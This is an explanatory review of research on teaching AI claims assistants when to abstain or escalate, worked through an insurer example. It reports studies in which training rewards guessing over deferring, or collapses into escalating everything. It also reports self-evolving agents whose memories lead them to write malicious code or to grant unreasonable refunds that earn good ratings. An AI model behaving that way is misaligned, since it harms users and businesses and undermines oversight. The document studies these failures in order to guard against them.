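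The formula may also explain why too many unanswerable problems do harm. A model that couldn't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones would have to treat u as the share of unanswerable problems in the training mix. At 10%, refusing would earn more reward on average than answering only on problems the model solves less than 11% of the time. At 50%, refusing would earn more on every problem the model isn't certain to solve. Shi and colleagues found that a 50% mix cut Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems from about 55% to 45%. Real models can partly tell the difference, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

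### How ordinary post-training affects abstention

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for the same loss in models that other groups had trained for general use. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. Others rest on a false premise, ask about something nobody knows, or depend on opinion or recent events. A language model judged whether each response abstained, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

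Tülu 3, a family of open models, was useful here because its developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. In the first stage, the model imitated good responses, and in the second it learned from preferences between pairs of responses. Over these two stages, abstention improved on most kinds of question but got worse on questions with missing context. The third stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, lowered abstention.

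In the study's best-known result, abstention fell by 24% on average in two models trained to reason at length, compared with the models they were built from. It fell even on mathematics and science questions. But both models learned mainly by imitating another model's written reasoning, so the Tülu comparison is better evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning.

Letting the reasoning models think for longer raised their accuracy, but abstention stayed flat or fell. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. The insurer might therefore find a usable warning in an assistant's working even when the final decision doesn't include one.

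The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Among the 20 models, size made almost no difference to abstention. A system prompt listing situations that call for abstention helped, which suggests the models already had some ability to abstain that they weren't using.

Evidence on stating penalties in the prompt is mixed. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would carry a penalty of up to 100 times the reward for a right one, and the models typically still abstained less than 1% of the time. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, had more success by also asking for a confidence figure, offering points for abstaining, and listing principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. GPT-5 mini then declined 44% of a set of obscure factual questions and got 36% of the rest wrong, compared with an error rate of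 53% under a plain prompt. Withholding the 44% of answers in which the same model stated the least confidence gave a slightly lower error rate of 32%.

### Rewarding a useful refusal

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a model to refuse unanswerable problems and say what was missing from them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on the mathematics problems that Shi and colleagues created, with about 30% unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earned 0.3, and a correct account of what was missing earned another 0.7. On an answerable problem, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal −1.

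The table gives results on their own test set, including versions of the model trained without one of the ingredients.

| Model | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions right | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| Full method | 68.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |
| No unanswerable training data | 4.4% | 67.5% | 0.5% |
| No penalty for needless refusal | 82.4% | 46.1% | 36.2% |

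Compared with the original model, the full method looks better at both answering and refusing. But the same model could have reached 67.5% on answerable questions (third row), so learning to refuse lowered its accuracy on them by about 10 points.

The trained model also identified the missing information in 55.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 0.6% before training. Without the extra reward for this, it did so in 50.2%, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the training, particularly the worked examples. The insurer could build similar training data from its log if reviewers record what they had to find out. "Escalate: occupancy not recorded" would then receive a higher reward than "escalate", and would save the next reviewer some time.

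### Artificial gaps and real claims

The altered problems most resemble the burst-pipe claims, since both lack a fact that decides the answer. But a deleted condition is usually noticeable in a mathematics problem, whereas a burst-pipe file looks complete because the claim form never had a field for occupancy. To recognise that something is missing, the assistant has to know that cover depends on occupancy. The insurer could create practice cases by deleting entries from audited claims, but the assistant might learn only to notice blank fields.

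The training also transferred unevenly to other tests. Liang and colleagues' model refused 91.4% of the unanswerable factual questions used by Shi and colleagues, up from 82.3%. In another test, it refused only 40.1% of multiple-choice questions with no correct option, up from 30.0%.

A bigger problem is that most escalated claims can be answered from the file. In the earlier example, reviewers settled 1,500 of the 2,000 weekly escalations this way. Suppose the assistant has a 60% chance of getting one of these right, which is below the threshold, so it should escalate. The claim would still count as answerable under both reward schemes. The scheme from Shi and colleagues gives an average reward of 0.6 for answering and 0 for escalating, and the one from Liang and colleagues gives 0.6 and −1. Training on the whole log with either scheme would teach the assistant to notice missing information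 and to guess on all other claims.

These experiments are therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning removes refusal when refusing isn't rewarded, and that a fairly small change to the data can restore some of it. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model will defer on a claim that a reviewer could settle but the model can't.

### Penalising wrong answers

More relevant evidence comes from studies where every question has an answer and the model loses points for getting it wrong. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer factual questions using retrieved documents. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which put the threshold at 0.50. When the reward distinguished only right answers from wrong ones, the model got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong, and almost never abstained. When abstention was scored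 separately, it got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, and abstained on 24.0%. Right answers fell by about 4 percentage points and wrong ones by about 20. On a subset so hard that almost no method found the right answer, the model trained with the separate abstention score abstained 84.5% of the time.

If abstaining earns a instead of 0, the threshold becomes (a + L) / (1 + L). Wei and colleagues tried abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Abstention rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, as the formula predicts, and wrong answers fell. They prefer a reward of 0 because it gave the best overall score, but that score also counts abstention as 0, so it favours that choice. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues also found in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) that the size of the abstention reward controls the balance between accuracy and wrong answers.

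Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found a larger loss when the same model had to answer from memory. Their own method uses the model's attempts at a question to judge whether the model can solve it. Abstaining scores −1 if at least one attempt in the group is right, and 1 if none is. The last column applies the insurer's prices to 100 questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Cost per 100 |
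|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | $2,825 |
| 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | $2,185 |
| 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | $1,111 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | $1,241 |

Gao and colleagues rate their method best on a measure that balances errors against lost answers, but the plain penalty costs less at the insurer's prices. Sending all 100 questions to reviewers would cost $1,000, less than any row in the table, so a model this weak on such questions shouldn't answer them without a stricter threshold.

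KARL's test of what a model can solve would also fail on claims with only two possible decisions. An assistant that guesses at random between "covered" and "not covered" will be right at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time. Training would then punish it for escalating a claim it could only guess at. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), on agents that search for information, uses a finer measure. It starts with a refusal reward equal to 1 minus the estimated chance of a right answer, then adjusts for too much or too little refusal across the batch. Before that adjustment, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering when the chance of a right answer is below 0.50, no matter how serious an error would be.

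### Setting the size of the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth, and varied the penalty for wrong answers from 0 to 20. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1 to 5, errors fell below 2%. The model abstained far more often on puzzles it was likely to get wrong, skipping roughly 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones.

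The trade-off was less favourable on harder mathematics problems. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34.4% of problems. With a penalty of 1, it was right on 87.6% and wrong on 6.25%. At the insurer's prices, 100 problems would cost $570 with no penalty, about $374 with a penalty of 1 and $481 with a penalty of 10. The larger penalty would cost more than the smaller one because the extra reviews would cost more than the errors they prevented.

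The penalty is also hard to change after training. When a backlog lowers the right threshold to 0.70, for example, the matching penalty drops to about 2.3. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model that reads the current penalty in its prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points for models trained separately, so an insurer would need a different model for busy weeks.

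### When training leads to deferring everything

A penalty can also make a model stop answering altogether. Gao and colleagues explain that early in training, many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining scores best in such a group, so training reinforces it before the model can learn the answers. In one of their runs, the model soon abstained on every question, so all its responses earned the same score and learning stopped.

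Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that this collapse can happen only if the model's average accuracy on the training questions is below the threshold. A batch of resolved claims meets that condition, because the assistant is right on 60% of them and the threshold is 80%. Answering them all would earn an average of 0.60 − 0.40 × 4 = −1.0 per claim. Escalating more often in general therefore improves the reward early in training, and the assistant may start to escalate easy claims too.

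Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mix of easy and hard factual questions. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering on a set of easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, although it still got 94% to 97% of them right when forced to respond. When the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the probability stayed at 1.000. A larger model stopped answering just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

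Developers usually add a term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but it gives little protection here because the pull fades, along with the reward signal, as answers become rare. Scaling scores within each group, a common practice, causes another problem. If one response in a group is an answer and the rest are abstentions, scaling keeps only the sign of the answer's score. A penalty of 4 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, which lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 0.80 to 0.50.

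The condition does not guarantee collapse. In the logic puzzles, the model came to abstain on every puzzle with a penalty of 20, but with a penalty of 10 it abstained on 97% of easy puzzles at one point and later recovered. Che and colleagues also built their training mix to meet the condition, used one family of models, and had the model choose whether to abstain in a single first word.

The insurer could avoid the condition by adding claims that the assistant usually gets right. Answered claims are 95% right, so adding four of them for every three resolved claims would raise the average to 80%. But only audited claims have checked answers, so 160 audits a week would be enough for only 120 of the 2,000 resolved claims.

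Starting with the simple reward and adding a penalty later has the opposite risk. Gao and colleagues first rewarded only right answers, then rewarded abstention as well in a second stage. By then the model no longer abstained in any of its attempts, so training had no abstentions to reinforce, and the model never abstained again. Using the simple reward on only half of the first-stage data preserved enough abstention for the second stage to work.

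Che and colleagues recommend against training the model to choose when to abstain. During training, the model answers every question and gives a confidence c between 0 and 1. It earns points for a right answer, plus 1 − (y − c)², where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The second term is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. On its own, this term would reward deliberately wrong answers. A model that has a 40% chance of being right and reports 0.4 earns 0.76 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 1. Giving 2 extra points for a right answer raises the first average to 1.56, so the model no longer gains by answering wrong on purpose.

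In their tests, this raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it answered from 47% to about 80%. The confidence estimates came from a small separate predictor that reads the model's internal state, so the tests don't show whether the model could state its confidence reliably in words. For the insurer, the main attraction is that only the threshold depends on how harmful an error is, and the insurer can change the threshold in a busy week without retraining the assistant.

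## Choosing what gets updated: the model, the deferral rule or a memory of past cases

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change the assistant's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its answers. The insurer could instead keep the weights fixed and adjust only the deferral rule. Or it could store resolved claims in a searchable memory and show the assistant the most similar ones with each new claim. Researchers have run versions of this loop, in which a system is updated using the cases it escalates, usually with a larger model in place of the human reviewer.

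### Small models that learn from a large one

An early version comes from Nie, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams*. A *cascade* is a series of models, ordered from cheap to expensive, in which each model either answers a query or passes it up. Theirs consisted of a logistic regression, which is among the simplest classifiers, then BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, and finally GPT-3.5 Turbo. It starts without any labelled data and handles each query as follows:

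1. At each small model, the query has some chance β of skipping straight to GPT-3.5, whatever the small model would have done.
2. Otherwise, the small model gives a probability for each possible answer. A separate deferral function, itself a tiny neural network, reads those probabilities and estimates the chance that the answer is wrong. If the estimate is above 0.5, the query moves up.
3. If the query reaches GPT-3.5, the system treats GPT-3.5's answer as the truth and stores it.
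4. The small models train on the stored answers, and the deferral functions train to predict where each small model disagrees with GPT-3.5.
5. β shrinks.

GPT-3.5 handled all of the first 160 film reviews, but by about the 4,000th it was receiving only 30% of them. The table gives results on four tasks, each with a limit on calls to GPT-3.5.

| Task | Queries | Calls allowed | Cascade accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy |
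|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in forum posts | 5,352 | 600 | 82.7% | 83.3% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 12,500 | 3,800 | 92.5% | 94.2% |
| Seven emotions | 3,833 | 2,700 | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Fact-checking | 3,256 | 2,800 | 78.5% | 80.0% |

In runs close to these limits, the cascade saved about 90%, 70%, 30% and 20% of the calls to GPT-3.5, in the order of the table. The 90% saving on hate speech should be read with care, because only about one post in nine was hateful and always answering "no" would have been right 89% of the time. Better evidence is that the cascade found 82.4% of the hateful posts, almost as many as GPT-3.5. On fact-checking, the small models could rarely replace GPT-3.5, so the system kept calling it.

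Learning when to defer accounted for a large part of the gain. Nie and colleagues also tested a version that trained the same small models but assigned queries to them at random, with learned probabilities that did not depend on the query. With the same limit on calls, this version scored 61.8% on the emotions task, compared with 69.8% for the cascade.

### What the deferral function never sees

The deferral function trains only on queries that reached GPT-3.5, since the system has nothing to compare the other answers with. At first every query goes to GPT-3.5, so none are excluded. Later, most of the training examples are queries that the function already defers, which is the selective feedback problem again.

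The random referrals in step 1 could fill the gap, but they soon become rare. The paper lists decay factors between 0.8 and 0.99. If β starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.97 after each query, it falls below 1% after about 150 queries, and a small model makes only about 33 random referrals in the whole run. A steady rate of random checks would avoid this.

The function also receives little information. When there are only two possible answers, the probabilities amount to a single number, so the function can only reinterpret the confidence score. If a model gave a car claim and a scooter claim the same score, the function would treat them the same way.

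The paper proves that the system's average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy. But the proof assumes that the models are updated with the loss on every query, while the real system learns the answer only for queries that reach GPT-3.5. The proof also assumes that GPT-3.5 is always right and that the loss is convex, which it isn't for BERT.

Nie and colleagues tested changing inputs by reordering the film reviews. Accuracy, averaged across different limits on calls, was 90.77% in the usual order, 90.23% when the shortest reviews came first, and 90.85% when all the comedies came last. These reorderings change the inputs only mildly, since people praise and criticise comedies in much the same words as other films. In the comedies-last test, two-thirds of the reviews came before any comedy, and average accuracy over the whole stream can't show whether the system deferred more when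 the comedies began.

A system can also update only the deferral rule, as Saketos and colleagues did. The model then never gets better at the claims it escalates, so the insurer would go on paying to review them.

### A memory of worked solutions

In *From Deferral to Learning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) improve a weak model without changing its weights. Their system, Inter-Cascade, uses GPT-3.5 Turbo as the weak model and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the strong one. If the weak model's confidence is below a threshold, the strong model answers the question and writes a *strategy*, a short account of how to solve problems of that kind. The system stores the question, strategy and answer together. For each later question, it adds the entries for the two most similar stored questions to the weak model's context before measuring its confidence.

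The table compares the same cascade with and without the memory. The last column shows the weak model's selective risk, which can be calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Questions | Passed on | Weak model's accuracy on all questions | Error rate on questions it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MetaMath) | 49.3% → 23.7% | 35.0% → 58.2% | 43.8% → 29.2% |
| Medical exams (MedMCQA) | 18.7% → 2.6% | 65.0% → 74.5% | 28.4% → 24.3% |
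| Mixed hard tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 33.0% → 23.8% | 49.0% → 49.9% | 41.2% → 38.8% |
| History of NASA | 26.7% → 22.5% | 66.2% → 66.7% | 24.5% → 24.6% |

On the first two sets, the weak model became more competent and passed fewer questions to the strong model. The largest gain was on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems that repeat with different names and numbers. The weak model's accuracy there rose from 15.0% to 48.1%, and the share of questions it passed on fell from 59.4% to 30.8%. With a better pair of models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method also reduced the share passed on in that set, from 19.1% to 9.9%.

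The effect on calibration is less clear. Wu and colleagues argue that calibration improved, because confidence moved up towards 1 and answers above any given confidence threshold were more often right. But calibration also requires confidence to match accuracy. On GSM-Symbolic, the weak model's confidence bunched between 0.9 and 1.0 while it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, which looks like overconfidence.

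The paper's proof that strategies help assumes that the weak model sends out no more wrong answers than before. On the four sets in the table, the number of wrong answers stayed level or rose slightly. On the medical questions, it went from 23.1 to 23.7 per 100 questions. The error rate fell only because the model kept more questions and got most of the extra ones right. These error rates are far above the insurer's 5%, partly because Wu and colleagues chose thresholds that allowed errors on 20% to 60% of the answers the weak model kept. They left the thresholds unchanged as the memory grew.

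### When the memory has nothing relevant

The search always returns two entries, even when they match poorly, so the first scooter claim might arrive with two bicycle claims attached. Wu and colleagues tested a similar situation by giving the weak model strategies picked at random. On the NASA questions, its accuracy fell from 66.2% to 65.2%, yet it deferred slightly less often, on 25.1% of questions instead of 26.7%. On GSM-Symbolic, it deferred on 54.2% instead of 59.4%, and the accuracy of the whole system fell from 66.0% to 63.6%. The differences are small, but they suggest that having examples makes the model defer less, whether or not the examples help.

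The content of the entries also matters. When the memory held similar questions and their answers but no strategies, the weak model's accuracy on the NASA questions dropped to 28.2%, and it escalated 65.1% of them. An escalation log that holds only claims and decisions has the same form. The insurer would probably do better to store the reviewer's reasons too.

Nobody checks the strategies in Inter-Cascade. By the paper's figures, about a quarter of the answers the strong model added to the memory on MetaMath were wrong. Even a right answer can come with bad reasoning. One stored strategy is for a problem about a fog bank that takes 114 minutes to cover 3 miles. The working has the fog crossing 99 miles in 2.6 minutes, but the final answer disregards that result and is correct, at 3,762 minutes.

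### Memories that weaken refusal

Inter-Cascade stores only the questions that the weak model passed on. Many *agents*, systems in which a language model carries out multi-step tasks, instead store lessons from their own work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how such a memory affects an agent's refusals. They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B fix software bugs for three rounds and write down what it learned, then asked it for 160 pieces of malicious code. The lessons lowered the agent's refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of requests that produced harmful code from 0.6% to 20.6%, although the model's weights did not change. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

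In another experiment, closer to the insurer's business, Shao and colleagues had a simulated customer-service agent handle 100 rounds of requests and store each one with the customer's rating. Every ten rounds, they gave it ten test queries. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and afterwards it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The timing is approximate because each test had only ten queries. A claims assistant that stored customer ratings could go wrong in the same way, since policyholders are happier when the insurer pays.

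The researchers also wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which some shortcut had earned good ratings. Across the models tested, an average of 71.8% of responses followed the history against the interests of the user or the business. Without the memory, none did. Because the researchers wrote the histories, this figure gives little indication of how often such histories arise.

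Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, extended the work to seven models, on web tasks and simulated household tasks. The agents stored experience only from harmless tasks, yet they carried out more harmful requests afterwards in all 21 comparisons. For example, the share GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 50% on one set of browser tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 17% to 23%. Retrieving more entries increased the share further, and the agents did not recover as they added more experience.

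Zhao and colleagues then read through cases that had turned from safe to unsafe. In most of them, the memory had supplied steps for completing a task, and the agent followed those steps when it should have stopped. But on the household tasks, 18% to 39% of the cases, depending on the model, turned unsafe because the memory fixed formatting errors that had previously made the agent fail, so that part of the increase reflects greater competence.

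### Refusing harm is not the same as deferring

The malware and browser experiments measured only refusal, so they are indirect evidence about deferral. An agent that refuses to write malware could probably write it, while an assistant escalates a burst-pipe claim because it lacks the knowledge to decide it correctly. A model might therefore lose one habit and keep the other.

The cause Zhao and colleagues propose could still apply to both. A memory of completed tasks contains many examples of acting and none of holding back, and an escalation log is similar because every resolved claim ends in a decision. The random strategies in Inter-Cascade are more direct evidence, though the effect there was much smaller.

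Zhao and colleagues also tried storing refusals, by letting agents gather experience from harmful tasks as well as harmless ones. They found that the stored refusals kept down the number of harmful requests the agents carried out, but the agents also refused some harmless tasks and so completed fewer of them. If deferral works similarly, adding entries such as "escalate: occupancy not recorded" would help with burst pipes but might also lead the assistant to escalate leaking dishwashers.

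### Whether the text in the memory drives the behaviour

A memory seems easier to audit than a set of weights because people can read it. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use what their memories contain by emptying, scrambling or replacing entries and checking whether performance changed. On most tasks, performance fell sharply when they altered full records of past tasks but hardly changed when they altered condensed lessons. One system, ReasoningBank, stores only condensed lessons. Removing them lowered its success on web tasks, but replacing their text with irrelevant advice or meaningless characters made little difference.

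This complicates the explanation for the lost refusals, because some of those experiments also used ReasoningBank. To test whether longer prompts alone had made agents less safe, the researchers removed the stored experience and lengthened the instructions by the same amount. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful browser requests, compared with 51% with the experience and 37% originally, so length wasn't the cause. But the control removed the whole section of past experience, and nobody tested a section filled with nonsense. The mere presence of such a section may therefore make an agent readier to act. An insurer that reads every entry and finds nothing wrong can't conclude that the memory is harmless. It would have to run the same claims with and without the entries and compare how many the assistant escalates.

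Memories also need pruning. In *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent that kept adding lessons without consolidating them improved at first, then did worse than it had with no memory. The paper's own system tries each task several times and adds a lesson only when some attempt fails or succeeds for the wrong reasons. It then compares the new lesson with related ones, merges or deletes entries, and states when each applies. On a set of web tasks, the system raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 64.2% to 72.9%, while ReasoningBank reached 64.4%.

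Song and colleagues measured task success, not deferral, but two of their ideas suit the claims log. An assistant that guesses "covered" on every burst pipe is right 70% of the time, but for the wrong reason, and a plain record of successes would store those correct guesses as good examples. Adding a condition to an entry, such as "applies only if someone has confirmed that the house was occupied", would show the assistant when not to rely on it.

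### Weighing the three routes

None of these studies compares all three routes on the same stream of cases, so the table below combines separate experiments with some reasoning about how each route works.

| | Model weights | Deferral rule | Memory of past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing a mistake | Restore an earlier version and lose everything learned since | Put the old rule back | Delete the entry, and any later entries that it influenced |
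| Inspecting a change | Only by testing | Often a few numbers that anyone can read | Readable text, which may not be what drives the behaviour |
| Spread to unrelated cases | Can be wide, and hard to predict | Affects every case with the same score, but changes no answers | Affects any case for which the search returns the entry |
| Effect on deferral | Training only on answers tends to weaken it | Direct, and correct only if the scores keep their meaning | Less deferral in most tests, even with irrelevant entries |

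Further training is a poor way to undo damage to the weights. Shao and colleagues gave a round of safety training to a model that had become less safe after training itself on coding tasks. Its share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training. They recommend keeping a version of the system from before each change and running safety tests before a change goes live. The model's safety declined gradually during self-training, so regular tests might have caught the problem, whereas the customer-service agent's memory went wrong within ten rounds.

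Deleting a bad memory entry is simple in Inter-Cascade because the strong model writes its strategies without seeing the memory, so a bad entry can't shape the ones it writes later. The memory is harder to clean up when an agent stores its own work. If the refund entry led the agent to grant ten more refunds, and each was rated well, the memory would hold eleven bad examples.

A memory has a clear advantage for rare claims because the assistant can read a reviewer's decision on the first scooter claim when the second arrives. Fine-tuning would probably need many more examples, and a rule based only on scores can't single out scooters. But the second claim may differ in a way that matters, and the assistant may still copy the first decision with high confidence. The insurer could keep escalating scooter claims while the memory fills, and compare the assistant's unsent answers with the reviewers'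 decisions.

For common claims that reviewers settle from the file, the insurer will soon have hundreds of examples, so updating the weights makes more sense. It also avoids lengthening every prompt. Longer prompts in Inter-Cascade more than doubled the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the weak model processed. If the insurer also uses a memory, its log should record which entries the assistant saw for each claim, along with the model version and the threshold. Otherwise the insurer can't tell which past decisions a bad entry affected.

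## Setting the deferral threshold again after retraining

After retraining, the insurer's threshold may still be 0.80, but a different model produces the scores. Suppose one group of claims used to score 0.75, so they went to reviewers, and the assistant was right on 75% of them. After retraining, the same claims score 0.85 and the assistant is right on 77%. It now answers them, although 77% is below the break-even point of 80%. Scores can also drift down, which sends reviewers claims the assistant could have handled.

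### One deferral rate, two error rates

Suppose escalations fall from 20% of claims to 12% after retraining. The assistant now answers 8,800 claims a week, 800 more than before, and still gets 400 of the original 8,000 wrong. If it is right on 90% of the extra 800, selective risk is 480 / 8,800, or 5.5%, and the weekly cost drops from $40,000 to $36,000. If it is right on only 60% of them, selective risk is 720 / 8,800, or 8.2%, and the weekly cost rises to $48,000, even though the deferral rate is the same 12%.

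The weekly random audit would take longer to distinguish these cases, since it would find about 9 errors in the first and 13 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A targeted audit is much faster. The insurer can run the old version silently on the same week's claims to identify the 800 it would have escalated, then have reviewers check 50 of them. They would find about 5 errors in the first case and 20 in the second. If the insurer treats 12 or more errors as a warning, it has less than a 1% chance of drawing the wrong conclusion in either case. The check costs $500.

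Running both versions also shows how many claims moved in each direction. A net drop of 800 escalations could mean that the new version answers 1,100 claims the old one escalated and escalates 300 the old one answered. The random audit is still needed, because retraining may have made the assistant worse on the original 8,000 claims.

### How fine-tuning moves the scores

The broadest test of this problem is *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026). Researchers fine-tuned six models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on translation, questions about a passage, and school mathematics. They computed twelve confidence scores for each model on each task, giving 216 combinations of task, model and score. They call their measure calibration, but it measures how well a confidence score ranks outputs by quality. To calculate it, they discard outputs in order, starting with the least confident,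 and track the average quality of the rest. A perfect ordering gets 1 and a random one gets 0.

After fine-tuning, the measure worsened in 112 combinations and improved in 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the combinations that worsened and 47 of those that improved. The researchers concluded that nobody could have predicted from the original model whether the measure would worsen or improve.

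The even split comes partly from how the study counts changes, though. Some of the twelve scores rise with confidence and others, such as entropy, fall with it, and the study does not reverse the ones that fall. If fine-tuning improves the ranking by both token probability and entropy, one of the two is counted as getting worse. For average token probability alone, the ranking improved in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task and worsened in 5, four of them in mathematics. The direction of change therefore looks less random than it does in the overall figures. But the changes were often large, and an operator would still have to measure them.

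A fixed threshold also depends on the level of the scores, and the study found a clearer pattern in that level. Average token probability tended to rise with each pass over the training data, whether or not the answers improved. For the largest model on passage questions, 35.7% of the changes from one pass to the next raised confidence without improving the answer, and 16.1% raised both. A score based on disagreement among several sampled answers more often erred the other way, with confidence falling as quality rose. Two insurers could therefore retrain the same model on the same claims and see escalations move in opposite directions if they set thresholds on different scores.

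Scores also rose with an output's similarity to the training data. The researchers tested this only on the two smallest models, and the link was weak and did not appear in translation. But it matters for former exceptions, which by definition resemble recent training data. After a batch with many storm claims, the next storm claim may score higher because it looks familiar, even if the assistant has not learned the rule for deciding it.

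### Deciding before the model starts work

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of retraining Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. In fine-tuning, the model imitated a larger model's correct solutions. In reinforcement learning, it received a reward for each right answer. In *on-policy distillation*, it wrote its own solutions while the larger model supplied a target for each token.

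They measured the model's confidence before it had written anything, by how concentrated its predictions for the first token were. They counted a problem as solved if the most common answer among many attempts was right. The main measure was *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen solved problem has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen unsolved one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, a perfect ranking gives 1, and anything below 0.5 means that unsolved problems tend to score higher than solved ones.

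| Training | Average AUROC over four problem sets | AUROC on MATH500, the largest set |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.594 | 0.613 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.526 | 0.580 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 0.255 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 0.734 |

Some systems escalate at this stage to save the work of an attempt. After reinforcement learning, such a system would tend to keep the hard cases and escalate the easy ones. In the extreme case, the claims assistant would answer all 2,000 of its doubtful claims and 6,000 of the safer ones, and get 1,100 of the 8,000 wrong. If the insurer picked the 2,000 claims to escalate at random, the assistant would get only 960 wrong.

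An operator who knew the ranking was backwards could reverse it, which would turn 0.320 into 0.680, the best average in the table. But the operator would need labelled cases to know which way the ranking runs, and the next round of training could reverse it again.

The confidence of the model trained with reinforcement learning was useful once it had finished reasoning. Li and colleagues raised that model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% by taking a vote among only the most confident tenth of its attempts. The same filter lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4% for the fine-tuned model and from 58.5% to 53.5% for the distilled one. Towards the end of its reasoning, the distilled model became more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones. An insurer that retrains with reinforcement learning should therefore consider having the assistant draft a decision before the assistant decides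 whether to escalate. The study tested one fairly small model, and only on mathematics, so the insurer would have to check whether its own assistant behaves the same way.

A separate, fixed router that uses only the claim avoids the shift in scores. But it still predicts the old assistant's errors, so it would keep escalating former exceptions after the assistant had learned to handle them.

### Fresh labels for the new version

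To set the threshold again, the insurer needs labelled claims that the new version did not train on. An assistant that has memorised a claim will be confident and right about it, which doesn't show how it will do on claims it hasn't seen. The labels don't depend on the assistant's version, so the insurer can run the new version on claims that reviewers settled months ago, as long as the rules and the traffic have not changed much since.

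Resolved claims alone aren't enough to set the threshold, because they leave out every claim the old version answered. The insurer already audits 2% of answered claims, or 160 a week. If it also keeps a random 2% of resolved claims out of training, or 40 a week, the combined sample has the same mix as the traffic and doesn't need the weights that audits otherwise would. Six weeks gives 1,200 claims. The steps below use 200 to recalibrate the scores and the other 1,000 to choose a threshold.

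The mix of cases used for recalibration matters a great deal. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, fitted a recalibration map on trivia questions and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. With a threshold of 0.75, the models answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored worse than they would have by declining every question. A map fitted on PopQA and applied to trivia only made the models too cautious. If the insurer recalibrates on common claims and applies the result to rare ones, its model may handle claims it should defer.

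Even a small sample helps if it has the right mix. In another test, Moon gave one 7-billion-parameter model 1 point for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, again with a threshold of 0.75. Using its raw scores, the model averaged −0.887 points per question. Recalibrating with 100 labels raised the average to −0.042. With 200 labels it reached 0.023, and with 2,540 labels it reached only 0.036.

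### Recalibrating the scores

*Temperature scaling* is the simplest method. A model turns internal numbers, called logits, into probabilities, and this method first divides the logits by a constant T. For a yes-or-no decision with confidence c, the recalibrated confidence c′ satisfies

ln(c′ / (1 − c′)) = (1 / T) × ln(c / (1 − c)).

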